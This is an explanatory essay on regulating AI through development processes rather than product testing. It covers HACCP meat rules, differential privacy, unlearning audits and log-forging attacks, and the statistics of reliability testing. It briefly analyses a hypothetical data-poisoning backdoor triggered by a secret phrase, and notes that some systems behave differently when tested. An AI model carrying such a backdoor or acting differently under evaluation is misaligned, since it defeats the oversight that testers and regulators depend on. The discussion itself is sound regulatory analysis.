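# Regulating AI through its development process: management-based and process-based rules

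## Regulating how AI is made and regulating what it does

Process-based regulation governs how a firm makes and manages a product. Product regulation sets requirements for the finished product, such as a limit on the bacteria in ground beef. Governments have long used process rules for food, medicines and chemical plants, and in the 2020s legislators began to apply them to artificial intelligence. Under a process rule, an AI developer might have to document its training data, write down how it will control severe risks, or watch for accidents after release. A regulator who relies on product testing measures what the trained model, or an application built on it, does.

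Most of the vocabulary for comparing the two approaches comes from scholarship on regulating meat, chemicals and pollution, and it applies to AI with little change.

### Planning, acting and output

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides the work of any organisation into three stages: planning, acting and output. Output includes the goods a firm sells and side effects such as polluted water or injured workers. A regulator can intervene at any stage, and each stage calls for a different instrument.

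Performance-based regulation applies to output. It sets a result that the firm must reach or avoid and lets the firm choose the means. For example, a rule may cap workers' exposure to a chemical without prescribing how to ventilate the workplace. Technology-based regulation applies to the acting stage and prescribes a specific design, method or step. Many rulebooks use both. *Process and performance-based regulation* describes vehicle standards under which a door latch must withstand a specified pressure (a performance requirement) and the door must normally hinge at the front (a design requirement).

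Management-based regulation applies to planning. The firm must analyse its risks, write a plan to control them and, usually, carry it out. The rule lists what the plan must cover (hazards, measures against them, monitoring, staff training and a way of reviewing the whole), and the firm fills in the details. Some rules require only the plan. For example, a Massachusetts law that Coglianese and Lazer discuss required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but did not require them to follow it.

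The argument for regulating at the planning stage is that managers know their own plant better than any inspector does. Whether they use that knowledge to benefit the public depends on conditions such as how well the regulator can measure results.

### The means and ends grid

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 report on safety rules for high-hazard industries, classifies rules in two ways. A rule can require means (do this) or ends (achieve this). It can also target one cause of a problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of rule. The examples in the grid come from the chapter.

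| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Install a particular type of valve; build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level; show that everyone can leave a building in a set time |
| **Macro** | Analyse threats and risks; run a safety management programme and revise it at intervals | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards; avoid a transport accident |

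Technology-based rules are micro-means, performance-based rules are typically micro-ends, and management-based rules are macro-means. General duties and liability are macro-ends, since they require a firm to avoid the harm itself and make it pay if the harm occurs.

Car regulation shows the difference between micro and macro. The US road safety agency has hundreds of standards for things such as lighting, braking and stability, each aimed at one contributor to crashes. For fuel economy, the same agency sets an average that a maker's whole fleet must reach, and the maker decides what to do about weight and engines.

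The grid also shows that management-based rules are quite rigid about management, although they are commonly seen as the permissive option. They give firms flexibility over valves and procedures, but a firm may not substitute something else for the risk analysis. The National Academies wrote that such rules "literally tell firms how to manage themselves".

Labels in this field are used inconsistently. The same chapter lists "performance-based" as a common name for both micro-ends and macro-means rules, which are close to opposites. "Process-based" also varies in meaning. Coglianese and Lazer mention it as another writer's near-synonym for their own term, "management-based". *It runs in the family*, a review article, groups management-based regulation, enforced self-regulation, meta-regulation and some others as "process-oriented regulation". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) is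 broader still and treats the whole EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, as an example of "process and standards-based regulation". The broad sense suits AI better because AI laws mix prescribed steps with duties to plan. In this sense, process-based regulation is any rule about how a product is made and managed, and management-based regulation is the part of it in which the firm analyses its risks and writes its own plan.

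The place of disclosure rules in the grid depends on their purpose. The National Academies class them as micro-means if the purpose is to inform the public, but they belong with macro-means if it is to make managers notice a danger and deal with it. An AI law that requires developers to publish test results could be either.

### Tests, quality systems, audits and certificates

Product testing measures the finished product. For AI, a tester gives questions or tasks to the model, or to the application around it, and scores the results. This works best when the job is narrow. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum think it is reasonable to expect an AI-assisted car brake to pass the same tests as any other brake. They think it is much harder to write such a test for a general-purpose model that people use for thousands of different things.

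A quality management system, or QMS, is a firm's documented set of responsibilities, procedures, records and reviews for meeting stated requirements. It specifies, for example, who may approve a design change, where complaints go and how often managers review the results. Standards bodies publish requirements that any firm can adopt. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* describes ISO 14001, a similar international standard for environmental management. Under ISO 14001, a facility sets its own goals, assesses its progress and corrects problems, but the standard doesn't guarantee any particular level of performance.

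An audit checks what a firm does against its own documents or an outside standard. The auditor, who may be an employee, a customer, a regulator or a hired outsider, reads records, interviews staff and watches the work. Certification is an independent body's statement, issued after an audit, that a system, process or product meets a standard. Which of the three is certified matters, because a firm with an accurately certified management system can still make a bad product. Private buyers, as well as governments, rely on certificates. Ford, for example, announced in 1999 that its suppliers would have to obtain ISO 14001 certification.

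### The steps an AI model passes through

The developer of a large language model, a program that learns from text how to produce text, begins by collecting and filtering data. In pretraining, the developer runs that data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical parameters until it predicts the next fragment of text well. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. The developer then evaluates the model, releases it and monitors its use. In practice the order is looser, because developers also test during training and often return to post-training after release.

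A duty can attach at every one of these steps:

- **Data.** Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets a standard for the "statistical properties" of the data that developers of certain AI tools may use in training.
- **Pretraining.** President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded, covered developers' planned and ongoing training activities and the security measures that protected them.
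- **Post-training.** Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator could ask whether a firm has built suitable objectives into the formula that scores the model during training. It could also require red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.
- **Evaluation.** A rule can require the developer to run tests and record the results, without fixing a pass mark. Article 53 of the AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to document both training and testing.
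- **Release.** Article 43 lays down how providers of high-risk systems must show compliance, in some cases through their own internal control and in others through an outside body.
- **Monitoring.** Articles 72 and 73 oblige providers of high-risk systems to follow their products on the market and report serious incidents.

Some duties span several stages. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate risks from the models' development, placement on the market and use.

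More documentation at any step does not necessarily mean more checking. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) argues that under the AI Act, adding documents to a process the provider controls does not necessarily amount to independent verification.

It also matters which firm carries the duty, because the firm that trains a model is often not the one that deploys it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes defining a model as only the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as what someone builds with the model. If a law blurs this boundary, both firms may do the same work, or each may assume that the other is responsible. The developer's knowledge is also limited. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives the example of a bank that uses a general-purpose model in Frankfurt and London. The developer can document known biases in its training data, but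 it probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between the two offices.

### A process rule at work: meat and poultry

In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain, contaminated with *E. coli* O157:H7, killed four children and sickened 732 other people, according to the National Law Review. US law already put government inspectors in every meat plant, where they looked at and smelled the carcasses, a method known in the trade as "poke and sniff". Inspectors could not see or smell the bacteria. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the Department of Agriculture that employs the inspectors, estimated that contaminated meat and poultry caused as many as 4,000 deaths and 5 million illnesses a year.

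The US Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996) required every meat and poultry plant to adopt the HACCP method. Until then the agency had specified cooking times and temperatures for many products and required plants to get its approval for blueprints and equipment. The new rule moved responsibility for production decisions to the plants. Plants with 500 or more employees had to comply from January 1998, and the smallest from January 2000.

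For example, a plant that makes cooked beef patties starts with a hazard analysis. Staff draw a flow chart of the process and list the biological, chemical and physical hazards that could enter or grow at each step. The plant must control any hazard that is "reasonably likely to occur". *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (eCFR, 1996), the current text of the rule, defines this as a hazard that a prudent plant would set controls against because it has happened before or because there is a reasonable possibility that it will.

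For each such hazard, the plant picks a critical control point, a step at which it can prevent the hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. For *Salmonella* in patties, the obvious point is cooking. The plant then sets a critical limit, which has to be exact. FSIS's *Guidebook for the Preparation of HACCP Plans* (2021) gives the example of an internal temperature of 155°F for 22 seconds, and suggests that a plant might aim for 160°F so that it notices a drift before it breaches the limit. Other limits may be a maximum temperature of 50°F in a grinding room, or no visible faecal matter on a carcass.

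The plan must then state how staff will monitor the limit and how often. They record the actual temperature when they measure it, with the date and their initials. When a reading is outside the limit, the plant has to find and remove the cause, bring the step back under control, take steps to prevent a recurrence and keep any unsafe product off the market. Before a batch ships, someone reviews its records, and where practicable the reviewer is someone who did not make them. The plant also tests the plan when it is new, calibrates its instruments, and reassesses the plan every year and whenever something relevant changes, such as a supplier, a recipe or the volume of production.

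FSIS does not approve the plan in advance. Its inspectors read the plan and the records, watch the work and take samples. A plant can be sanctioned for its process alone. If it has no adequate plan or does not follow the rule, its meat may legally count as adulterated, even if a laboratory would find nothing wrong with it.

The 1996 rule also required slaughter plants to test for *E. coli* as a check on their process, and it set performance standards for *Salmonella*, so it was not purely management-based. The National Academies found that regulators tend to combine management-system rules with rules on specific sources of risk. There is a separate empirical literature on how much safer HACCP made meat.

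### One product under each instrument

A hypothetical company sells hospitals a model that ranks everyone in the emergency room by urgency, based on their age, symptoms and vital signs on arrival. Four regulators each write a rule for the model, and each prefers a different type of rule.

The technology-based rule reads: *The developer shall train the model only on visits for which two triage nurses independently assigned an urgency level, and shall not use race as an input.* An inspector can check both parts in an afternoon. But Coglianese and Crum point out that a model without access to race can still learn to discriminate from variables that correlate with it, such as a postcode. The developer could fully comply with the rule and still sell a model that discriminates against some patients by making them wait longer.

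The performance-based rule reads: *Of the patients who die or enter intensive care within 24 hours of arrival, the model shall place at least 98 per cent in the top two urgency bands, and it shall place no more than 30 per cent of all patients there.* Without the second half, a model could pass by ranking everybody as urgent. A test is feasible because the tool is narrow and its job can be defined. But the score depends on which hospital's patients are in the test set and how well the hospital treated them. If a patient recovered because a good nurse saw them at once, they count in the data as someone who was never in danger.

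The management-based rule reads: *The developer shall identify the ways in which the ranking could harm patients, set a control and a limit for each, monitor the limits, correct any breach, keep records, and reassess the plan yearly and whenever the model or the patients change.* The company supplies all the specifics. It might decide that the main hazard is a heart attack with unusual symptoms. As a control, it might have a nurse who can overrule the ranking, and it might limit the rate of upward corrections to 2 in 100. Above that rate, the hospital goes back to ranking by hand until the company finds the cause. The regulator reads the plan and the override log, and must be competent enough to recognize that 2 in 100 may be the wrong limit, or that tired nurses may have stopped overruling the model.

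The general duty reads: *The developer and the hospital shall keep the ranking free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm.* It contains no instructions for doing so, and it works mostly by making them fear what a court will do afterwards.

Suppose the company does everything in its plan under the management-based rule. Overrides stay below the limit, the records are in order and the regulator has read them without objection. A man with a tearing aorta and unremarkable vital signs still dies after four hours in the waiting room. The meat rule partly addresses the equivalent case. FSIS may find a plant's system inadequate because the plant produced or shipped adulterated product, which is a separate ground from staff failing to do their tasks. For AI, which steps between the raw data and the hospital ward should carry duties remains an open question. So does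 what has to change, and who answers for the harm, when a developer follows an approved process and the result is unsafe anyway.

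## Properties of a training procedure and properties of a trained model

Whether an approved process can guarantee a safe result depends partly on what kind of property the law regulates. Anyone who has the model file can measure properties of the finished model, but examining the file won't reveal properties of the way it was made. Similarly, an inspector can't tell from a winning lottery number whether the draw was fair or the organiser chose his cousin's ticket, so he has to examine the draw.

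### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records. It wants the model to learn general patterns, such as which symptoms go together, without exposing the record of any one patient, say Alice. Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of this aim. The standard textbook on it is Dwork and Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014). A randomised algorithm M satisfies the definition if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

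Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- M is the whole procedure that turns data into an output. Training a neural network usually counts as a randomised algorithm, because the developer starts from random parameters and feeds in the examples in random order.
- D and D′ are the real data and the same data with Alice's record swapped for another. The condition covers every such pair, so it protects all the patients.
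- S is any collection of outputs that someone might care about, such as all the models that would correctly complete the sentence "Alice's diagnosis is".
- Pr is a probability over M's own random choices, with the data held fixed.
- ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0 (and δ = 0) they must be equal. At ε = 0.1 one can exceed the other by about 10.5 per cent, and at ε = 1 by a factor of about 2.7.
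- δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the ratio. Developers keep it far below one divided by the number of records. At δ = 0.01, a procedure could publish each record in full with a probability of 1 per cent and still qualify.

D and D′ can change places, so the bound works in both directions.

Both sides of the inequality are about M, not the particular model that the hospital ends up with. Smith writes in *Privacy in Statistics and Machine Learning Lecture 4* that "differential privacy is a condition on the algorithm", so a published table cannot itself be differentially private.

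Randomised response, a survey method from 1965, shows this on a small scale. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, explains it with a survey that asks people whether they kept to social distancing rules in the pandemic. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they tell the truth. On tails they flip again and answer "Yes" for heads and "No" for tails. Someone who broke the rules therefore answers "No" 75 per cent of the time, and someone who kept them answers "No" 25 per cent of the time. The ratio is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. An outsider who thought it 50 per cent likely that a person broke the rules can be at most 75 per cent sure after seeing the answer. The protection comes entirely from the coin flips, because a recorded "No" looks the same as it would in an ordinary survey.

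### Two identical files

The same point holds for models. Let D be the hospital's patient records, and let w be one particular file of weights, the numerical parameters of a model.

Procedure A ignores the data and always outputs w, which an engineer wrote before the hospital had any patients. The two probabilities in the definition are therefore always equal, so A satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

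Procedure B trains on the data without adding noise, and its engineer has fixed the starting parameters and the order of the examples in advance. It also happens to output w when run on D, but it outputs a different file when run on D′, where someone else's record replaces Alice's. If S contains only w, the probability that B's output is in S is 1 for D and 0 for D′, so the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. Whatever the value of ε, this holds only if δ is 1, and every procedure satisfies the definition when δ is 1.

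The two files are identical, but A has the strongest possible guarantee and B has none. Suppose a snoop knows every record except Alice's and knows that the hospital ran B. He can try each possible diagnosis for Alice, run B on the result, and rule out every diagnosis that does not produce w. If the hospital ran A, he learns nothing about her diagnosis this way. His inference relies on both the file and how it depends on the data, and only the procedure determines that dependence.

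B is very unlikely to produce exactly w in a model with billions of parameters, but if it does, a privacy test that examines only the file has to give both hospitals the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. A test can still catch some violations. If a model reproduces Alice's record word for word, that is strong evidence against its developer's claim to have trained it with a small ε. A model that reproduces nothing could have come from either kind of procedure.

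Researchers tried to define privacy as a property of the output. Under a criterion called k-anonymity, every row in a published table must match at least k − 1 others in the details that outsiders might already know, such as age and postcode. Smith gives a table of twelve hospital patients that meets this criterion with k = 4. All four patients in their thirties have cancer, so anyone who knows that a 35-year-old neighbour is in the table knows his diagnosis. A second table meets the criterion with k = 6. Alice, who is 28, is in both tables, and AIDS is the only condition found in both of her groups, so someone who knows her details and that she is in both tables can infer that she has AIDS.

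Choosing the right kind of definition doesn't settle how strict the rule should be. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* derives the most an attacker can learn at each value of ε. At ε = 5, an attacker who starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a person is in the data can end up 94 per cent sure. A law that required "differential privacy" without setting a maximum ε would require very little.

### Deleting a person's data

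European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased. Erasing a record from a database does not remove its influence on models already trained on it. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove that influence. In exact unlearning, the developer deletes the record and retrains the model from scratch. Because this is very expensive for large models, researchers have proposed approximate unlearning, in which the developer adjusts the existing parameters until they resemble what retraining would have produced.

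*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, describes two kinds of test for whether a model has forgotten deleted data. Behavioural tests examine how the model responds to particular inputs. Parametric tests measure the distance between the model's parameters and those of a reference model trained without the deleted data, and the model passes if the distance is below a threshold.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that no test of the parameters can define unlearning, because the same parameters can come from training with the record or without it. They show how a dishonest developer could exploit this:

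1. During training, the developer keeps a log of the parameters after each step and the small batch of examples used in that step. An auditor can recompute any step and accept it if the result is within a small tolerance of the logged parameters. Some tolerance is necessary because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware.
2. Alice asks the developer to delete her record. The developer finds every step whose batch contained it.
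3. Each training step depends on the batch only through an average over its examples. The developer draws many batches at random from the remaining data and picks the one whose average moves the parameters in almost the same way.
4. The developer writes this batch into the log in place of the original and leaves all the logged parameters alone.
5. The forged log passes the audit. It contains no trace of Alice, and the model hasn't changed at all.

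If batches without Alice's record can reproduce the training updates of batches that include it, the same model both has and has not unlearned the record, so "unlearned" does not describe the model. Matching batches should exist because averages over large batches from the same population converge. The chance that a batch's update differs from the mean update by more than t is at most σ²/(b·t²), where σ² measures how much updates from single examples vary and b is the batch size. As b grows, the chance of finding a matching batch approaches 1 for any tolerance.

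Thudi and colleagues also tested the attack on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 examples, the forged steps differed from the logged parameters by about one millionth. When they drew substitutes from only 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below one ten-thousandth. They concluded that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. They did not claim that their attack defeats every checking scheme.

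Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) extended the attack in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, showing that a developer could use forged logs to deny the result of a membership inference test, which estimates whether a given record was in the training data. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) then cast doubt on the attack by giving conditions under which no other batch could have produced a given training step. An auditor can check these conditions on the logged parameters, and they held at every step sampled in the experiments.

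Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether an error of one millionth is small. They recomputed training steps for several kinds of network, including the transformers behind language models, and measured the differences caused by hardware and software alone. The errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who set the tolerance at the level of ordinary noise would catch them. The theory is less settled. They accept that infinitely many batches may match a step perfectly, and only conjecture that finding one made of valid data, such as images with permissible pixel values, is computationally infeasible.

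Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved that matching examples occupy a tiny share of the space of possible data, and that the share shrinks rapidly as the tolerance gets stricter, so drawing one by chance is very unlikely. Rarity alone doesn't stop a forger who searches deliberately, but Dixit and colleagues argue that the forger would have to use strange-looking examples that a statistical test could detect.

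These replies seriously weaken the claim that training logs prove nothing. They don't show that unlearning is a property of the finished model, because every check in them uses the log, which is a record of the procedure. A developer can also forge the log undetectably, however strict the tolerance, if it holds a second, identical copy of Alice's record that it never used. Swapping the copies in the log introduces no error.

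Outputs are also unreliable evidence of unlearning in large language models. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes output that looks unlearned from an actual change in the model. Because the provider under audit controls the outputs, the paper proposes examining the model's internal activations instead. According to the paper, a difference in activations is not proof either, since ordinary updates also shift them. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven methods and found that none could simultaneously forget the data, keep the model useful, hide who was in the data, and leave evidence of deletion. It proposes giving auditors internal access that ordinary users don't get.

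### Lawful data and announced rules

Whether a developer obtained its data lawfully is an even simpler case. Suppose two developers train on the same novel in a country where that requires the author's permission. One has permission, and the other copied the novel from a pirate site. If everything else is equal, the two models are identical, and comparing their files can't show which one is the product of an infringement.

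Technical tests can settle part of such a dispute. In a talk on *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Teodora Baluta offered the unforgeability test as a way for courts to resolve artists' lawsuits over training data. The test could help establish that a work was in a particular batch, but a court would look to contracts and download records to determine whether its use was permitted. Thudi and colleagues make a related point about deletion, that even if an auditor knew exactly which data went into each computation, regulators would still need rules about where the data came from.

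Government decisions can have a comparable property, which Joshua Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity in the law review article *Accountable algorithms* (2017). A 2016 summary of the article defines it as the property that an authority makes decisions "under a pre-announced rule consistently applied in all cases". A letter refusing someone a visa reads the same whether the official applied a published rule or invented a new one. Kroll and colleagues use cryptography to show that an authority followed its rule without publishing every detail of it. For example, the authority could lock in the rule before the first decision, as if in a sealed envelope, and later prove that each decision followed from it.

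A terrible rule can satisfy procedural regularity. An authority that announces it will reject everyone born on a Tuesday, and then does so, is procedurally regular. Kroll and colleagues treat the property as a basis for further investigation. Once people know that one fixed rule produced all the decisions, they can ask whether the rule discriminates or breaks the law.

### Properties of the model itself

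Other properties depend only on the finished model and how people use it. Once someone specifies the patients, the settings and what counts as an error, the hospital's triage model has a definite error rate, which a finite test can only estimate. That rate doesn't depend on who trained the model or how. If procedures A and B both output the file w, the two models make the same mistakes on the same patients.

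Most of the harms that worry AI regulators depend on the trained model and how it is used. For example, whether a chatbot gives usable instructions for culturing a pathogen depends on its weights, the software around them and what the user types. A rule about the training procedure can reduce such harms only indirectly, to the extent that the procedure makes the bad behaviour less likely.

### How a process can be linked to an outcome

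A process can be linked to an outcome by definition, by proof or validated probability, or by statistical association. The strength of a process rule depends on which kind of link it relies on.

A process and an outcome are linked by definition when the outcome is that the process took place. Examples are training on lawfully obtained data and procedural regularity. Full compliance guarantees the outcome, but people often want more than the outcome the law defines. For example, someone who asks for deletion usually wants privacy. *Forget Unlearning* shows that even honest retraining without the record may not provide it, because when people decide to delete their data after seeing a published model, the remaining records can carry information about the deleted ones.

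A process is linked to an outcome by proof or validated probability when there is good reason to believe that it yields the outcome at a known rate. In differential privacy, a theorem bounds what an attacker can learn. Manufacturers more often rely on process validation, which means gathering evidence that a process reliably gives the required result. They use it where they can't check every item. A plant can't test every beef patty for *Salmonella*, since the test destroys the patty. But laboratories can measure how many bacteria survive the plant's cooking step, and the bacteria die in much the same way every day. The assurance holds only within the conditions the laboratory studied, such as the thickness and fat content of the meat.

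A statistical association is much weaker. Suppose an insurer finds that factories with a written safety plan have a fifth fewer accidents. The plans may prevent accidents, or careful managers may be more likely to write plans and would have had fewer accidents anyway. Even if the plans are the cause, the finding is an average over many factories and doesn't guarantee fewer accidents at any one of them.

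An inspector can establish that a quality management system exists, that staff follow it and that the records are complete. These facts are linked by definition to compliance with a duty to run such a system. Their link to a safe product is usually an association at best, supported by the reasonable idea that firms which look for hazards find more of them. If the system contains validated steps, it helps to ensure that staff perform them correctly every time. The patty plant's records are valuable because somebody has measured what the cooking step does to bacteria. The triage company records that nurses overruled its model rarely enough to stay under its limit, but nobody has measured how many patients that limit saves.

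### Differential privacy as a template for AI safety rules

Differential privacy is a process rule with a mathematical guarantee, and organisations such as the US Census Bureau, Apple and Google have worked on using it. An AI safety regulator could copy some of its features. The regulator could put the requirement on the procedure when firms could satisfy a rule about outputs without achieving its purpose, as happened with the k-anonymous tables. It could also state the required protection as a number, so that the two sides can argue about whether ε should be 1 or 5 instead of whether protection is "adequate".

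The privacy guarantee doesn't carry over to harmless behaviour, because its proof relies on limiting how much one person's data can affect the result. To publish the number of patients with green eyes, a hospital adds random noise to the true count. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so the hospital knows how much noise hides any one patient, whatever the data contain. Private training of a neural network typically uses the same idea. The developer caps how far each record can move the parameters at each step and adds noise. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the resulting model. Harmless behaviour depends on how the model responds to prompts that nobody can list in advance, and no known theorem derives it from a training procedure. Rating a model's answers and training it to refuse dangerous requests may well make it safer, but the evidence for that is experimental.

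A differential privacy guarantee also holds whatever is done to the model later, as long as nobody goes back to the original data. Safety training offers no such guarantee, because a customer can train the refusals away or connect the model to tools that make it more dangerous. Two releases with privacy guarantees of ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined guarantee of ε₁ + ε₂, but there is no similar formula for combining two models that each passed a safety review.

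Differential privacy can give such strong guarantees partly because it defines harm so narrowly. A study might show that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer might then raise a smoker's premium. That is a real loss to the smoker, but it would have happened whether or not he took part in the study, so it doesn't count as harm under this definition.

There is one safety problem to which the theorem applies directly. Suppose an attacker slips k documents into the training data in order to make the model explain how to produce nerve gas when a user types a secret phrase. Let S be the set of models that do this. Taking δ as 0 and applying the definition once for each document gives

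Pr[M(poisoned data) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(clean data) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned documents can multiply the chance of a dangerous model by at most 2.7. With a hundred, the factor is about 22,000, so the bound is useful only if the chance on clean data is extremely small. The inequality limits only the ratio between the chances with and without poisoning. A procedure that produces a dangerous model three times in ten on clean data can still be differentially private. To limit the danger, a regulator would also need to know the probability on clean data, which the definition of differential privacy doesn't specify.

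## What tests of a finished model cannot show

Whether a chatbot gives away a recipe for nerve gas depends on the finished model and how people use it, so testing the model is the obvious way to find out. People who want process rules as well argue that testing leaves four gaps. Tests only sample a model's behavior, so they can miss rare faults. Nobody can write a test for every use of a general-purpose model. Some systems behave differently when they are tested. And a model can cause harm during development, before there is a finished product to test. There is a serious objection to each of these claims, and none of the four claims shows that process rules would do better.

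### Rare faults

Suppose 1 per cent of the patties in a large batch are contaminated, and an inspector tests 20 of them, chosen at random. Each patty has a 99 per cent chance of being clean, so the chance that all 20 pass is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. The inspector would have to test 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one contaminated patty.

The same reasoning limits what a perfect test result can prove. If a product fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent. For large n,

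(1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For n = 20 the exact bound is 14 per cent, so an inspector who finds 20 clean patties can't rule out that one in eight is contaminated. To show that something fails less than once in a million trials, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails. A hospital with 50,000 emergency patients a year would need 60 years to try its triage model on three million of them.

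*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, calculates how long it would take to test software such as aircraft flight controls. Its example is software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 inputs in that time, so it must fail on fewer than three inputs in a million billion to meet that target. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years.

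Even then, one failure is weak evidence. If the tester sets the pass mark so that the test rejects a good system only 5 per cent of the time, a system that fails ten times as often will still pass more than half the time. Waiting for three failures largely solves that problem, but takes 342 years with the same 10,000 copies.

Developers usually repair a program when it fails, then estimate from the trend how reliable it has become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would meet the flight requirement, but finding the last of those 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

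Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, an observer with no other information should put the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another million is about 0.1 per cent. They also explained that repairs bring diminishing returns because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, which leaves the ones that hardly ever appear. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

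These numbers are bad partly because the target is strict. A regulator who can accept one failure in 1,000 needs only 3,000 trials without a failure. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although probably not in every case. He concluded that where measurement is possible, a firm that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk, which should worry supporters of process rules.

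Testing also takes less time when inputs can be checked faster than they arrive in real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month in real use and a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would cover the one-in-a-billion requirement. They thought this helped little with flight controls, which receive inputs constantly. A language model is closer to the favourable case, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and three million prompts are affordable. The sample size that makes this kind of testing impractical for flight controls is therefore not the main obstacle for AI.

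Marking the answers is harder. If an expert needs five minutes to judge whether an answer is dangerous, three million answers take 250,000 hours, or roughly 140 working years. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their earlier argument. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the test set-up and the method for telling right answers from wrong ones could be trusted.

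A second model could mark the first model's answers, but it may miss the same errors. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent failures would explain. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail. If a chatbot gives a subtly wrong drug dose, a marking model trained on similar text may well approve it.

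The acceptable failure rate also depends on how many people use the product. A chatbot that answers a billion prompts a day and fails on one in a million fails a thousand times a day.

### Validating a process when nobody can check the product

Medical device regulators have long dealt with products they can't check one by one. Testing a packaged syringe for sterility means opening it, which makes it unsellable. Manufacturers commonly aim for no more than one non-sterile item in a million, and a company would have to destroy about three million syringes to support that claim by sampling. *Sterile Packaging*, an article in the trade magazine MD+DI, calls end-of-line testing for such failures "difficult and not very useful".

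The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires process validation. Under section 820.75 of its old device rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), a manufacturer had to validate a process "with a high degree of assurance" if later inspection and testing could not fully verify the results. The duty applied only to those processes, so a firm that could fully check a part by measuring it could do that instead.

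FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) explains what inspectors expected to see:

1. The firm finishes developing the process and fixes its parameters, such as temperature and time. It can't validate a process that it is still changing.
2. It shows that it has installed the equipment correctly, and calibrates the equipment before and after the study. If the equipment is out of calibration at the end, the results are in doubt.
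3. It tests the process at the highest and lowest settings that it intends to allow, and shows that the product meets its specifications at both.
4. It examines the product for side effects. Radiation, for example, can sterilise a plastic device and also weaken it so that it breaks early.
5. Whenever it changes a procedure, a machine or the staff, it decides whether it must validate the process again, and records the reasons if it decides not to.

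Steam sterilisation shows how validation can support a claim that no feasible sample could. Suppose that, at a given temperature, every two minutes of steam kill 90 per cent of the remaining bacterial spores. A load that starts with a million spores has about one left after 12 minutes. After 24 minutes, the expected number is one-millionth. A laboratory can't observe that figure, but it can measure how quickly the spores die in the early minutes and extrapolate, because the same proportion dies in each interval.

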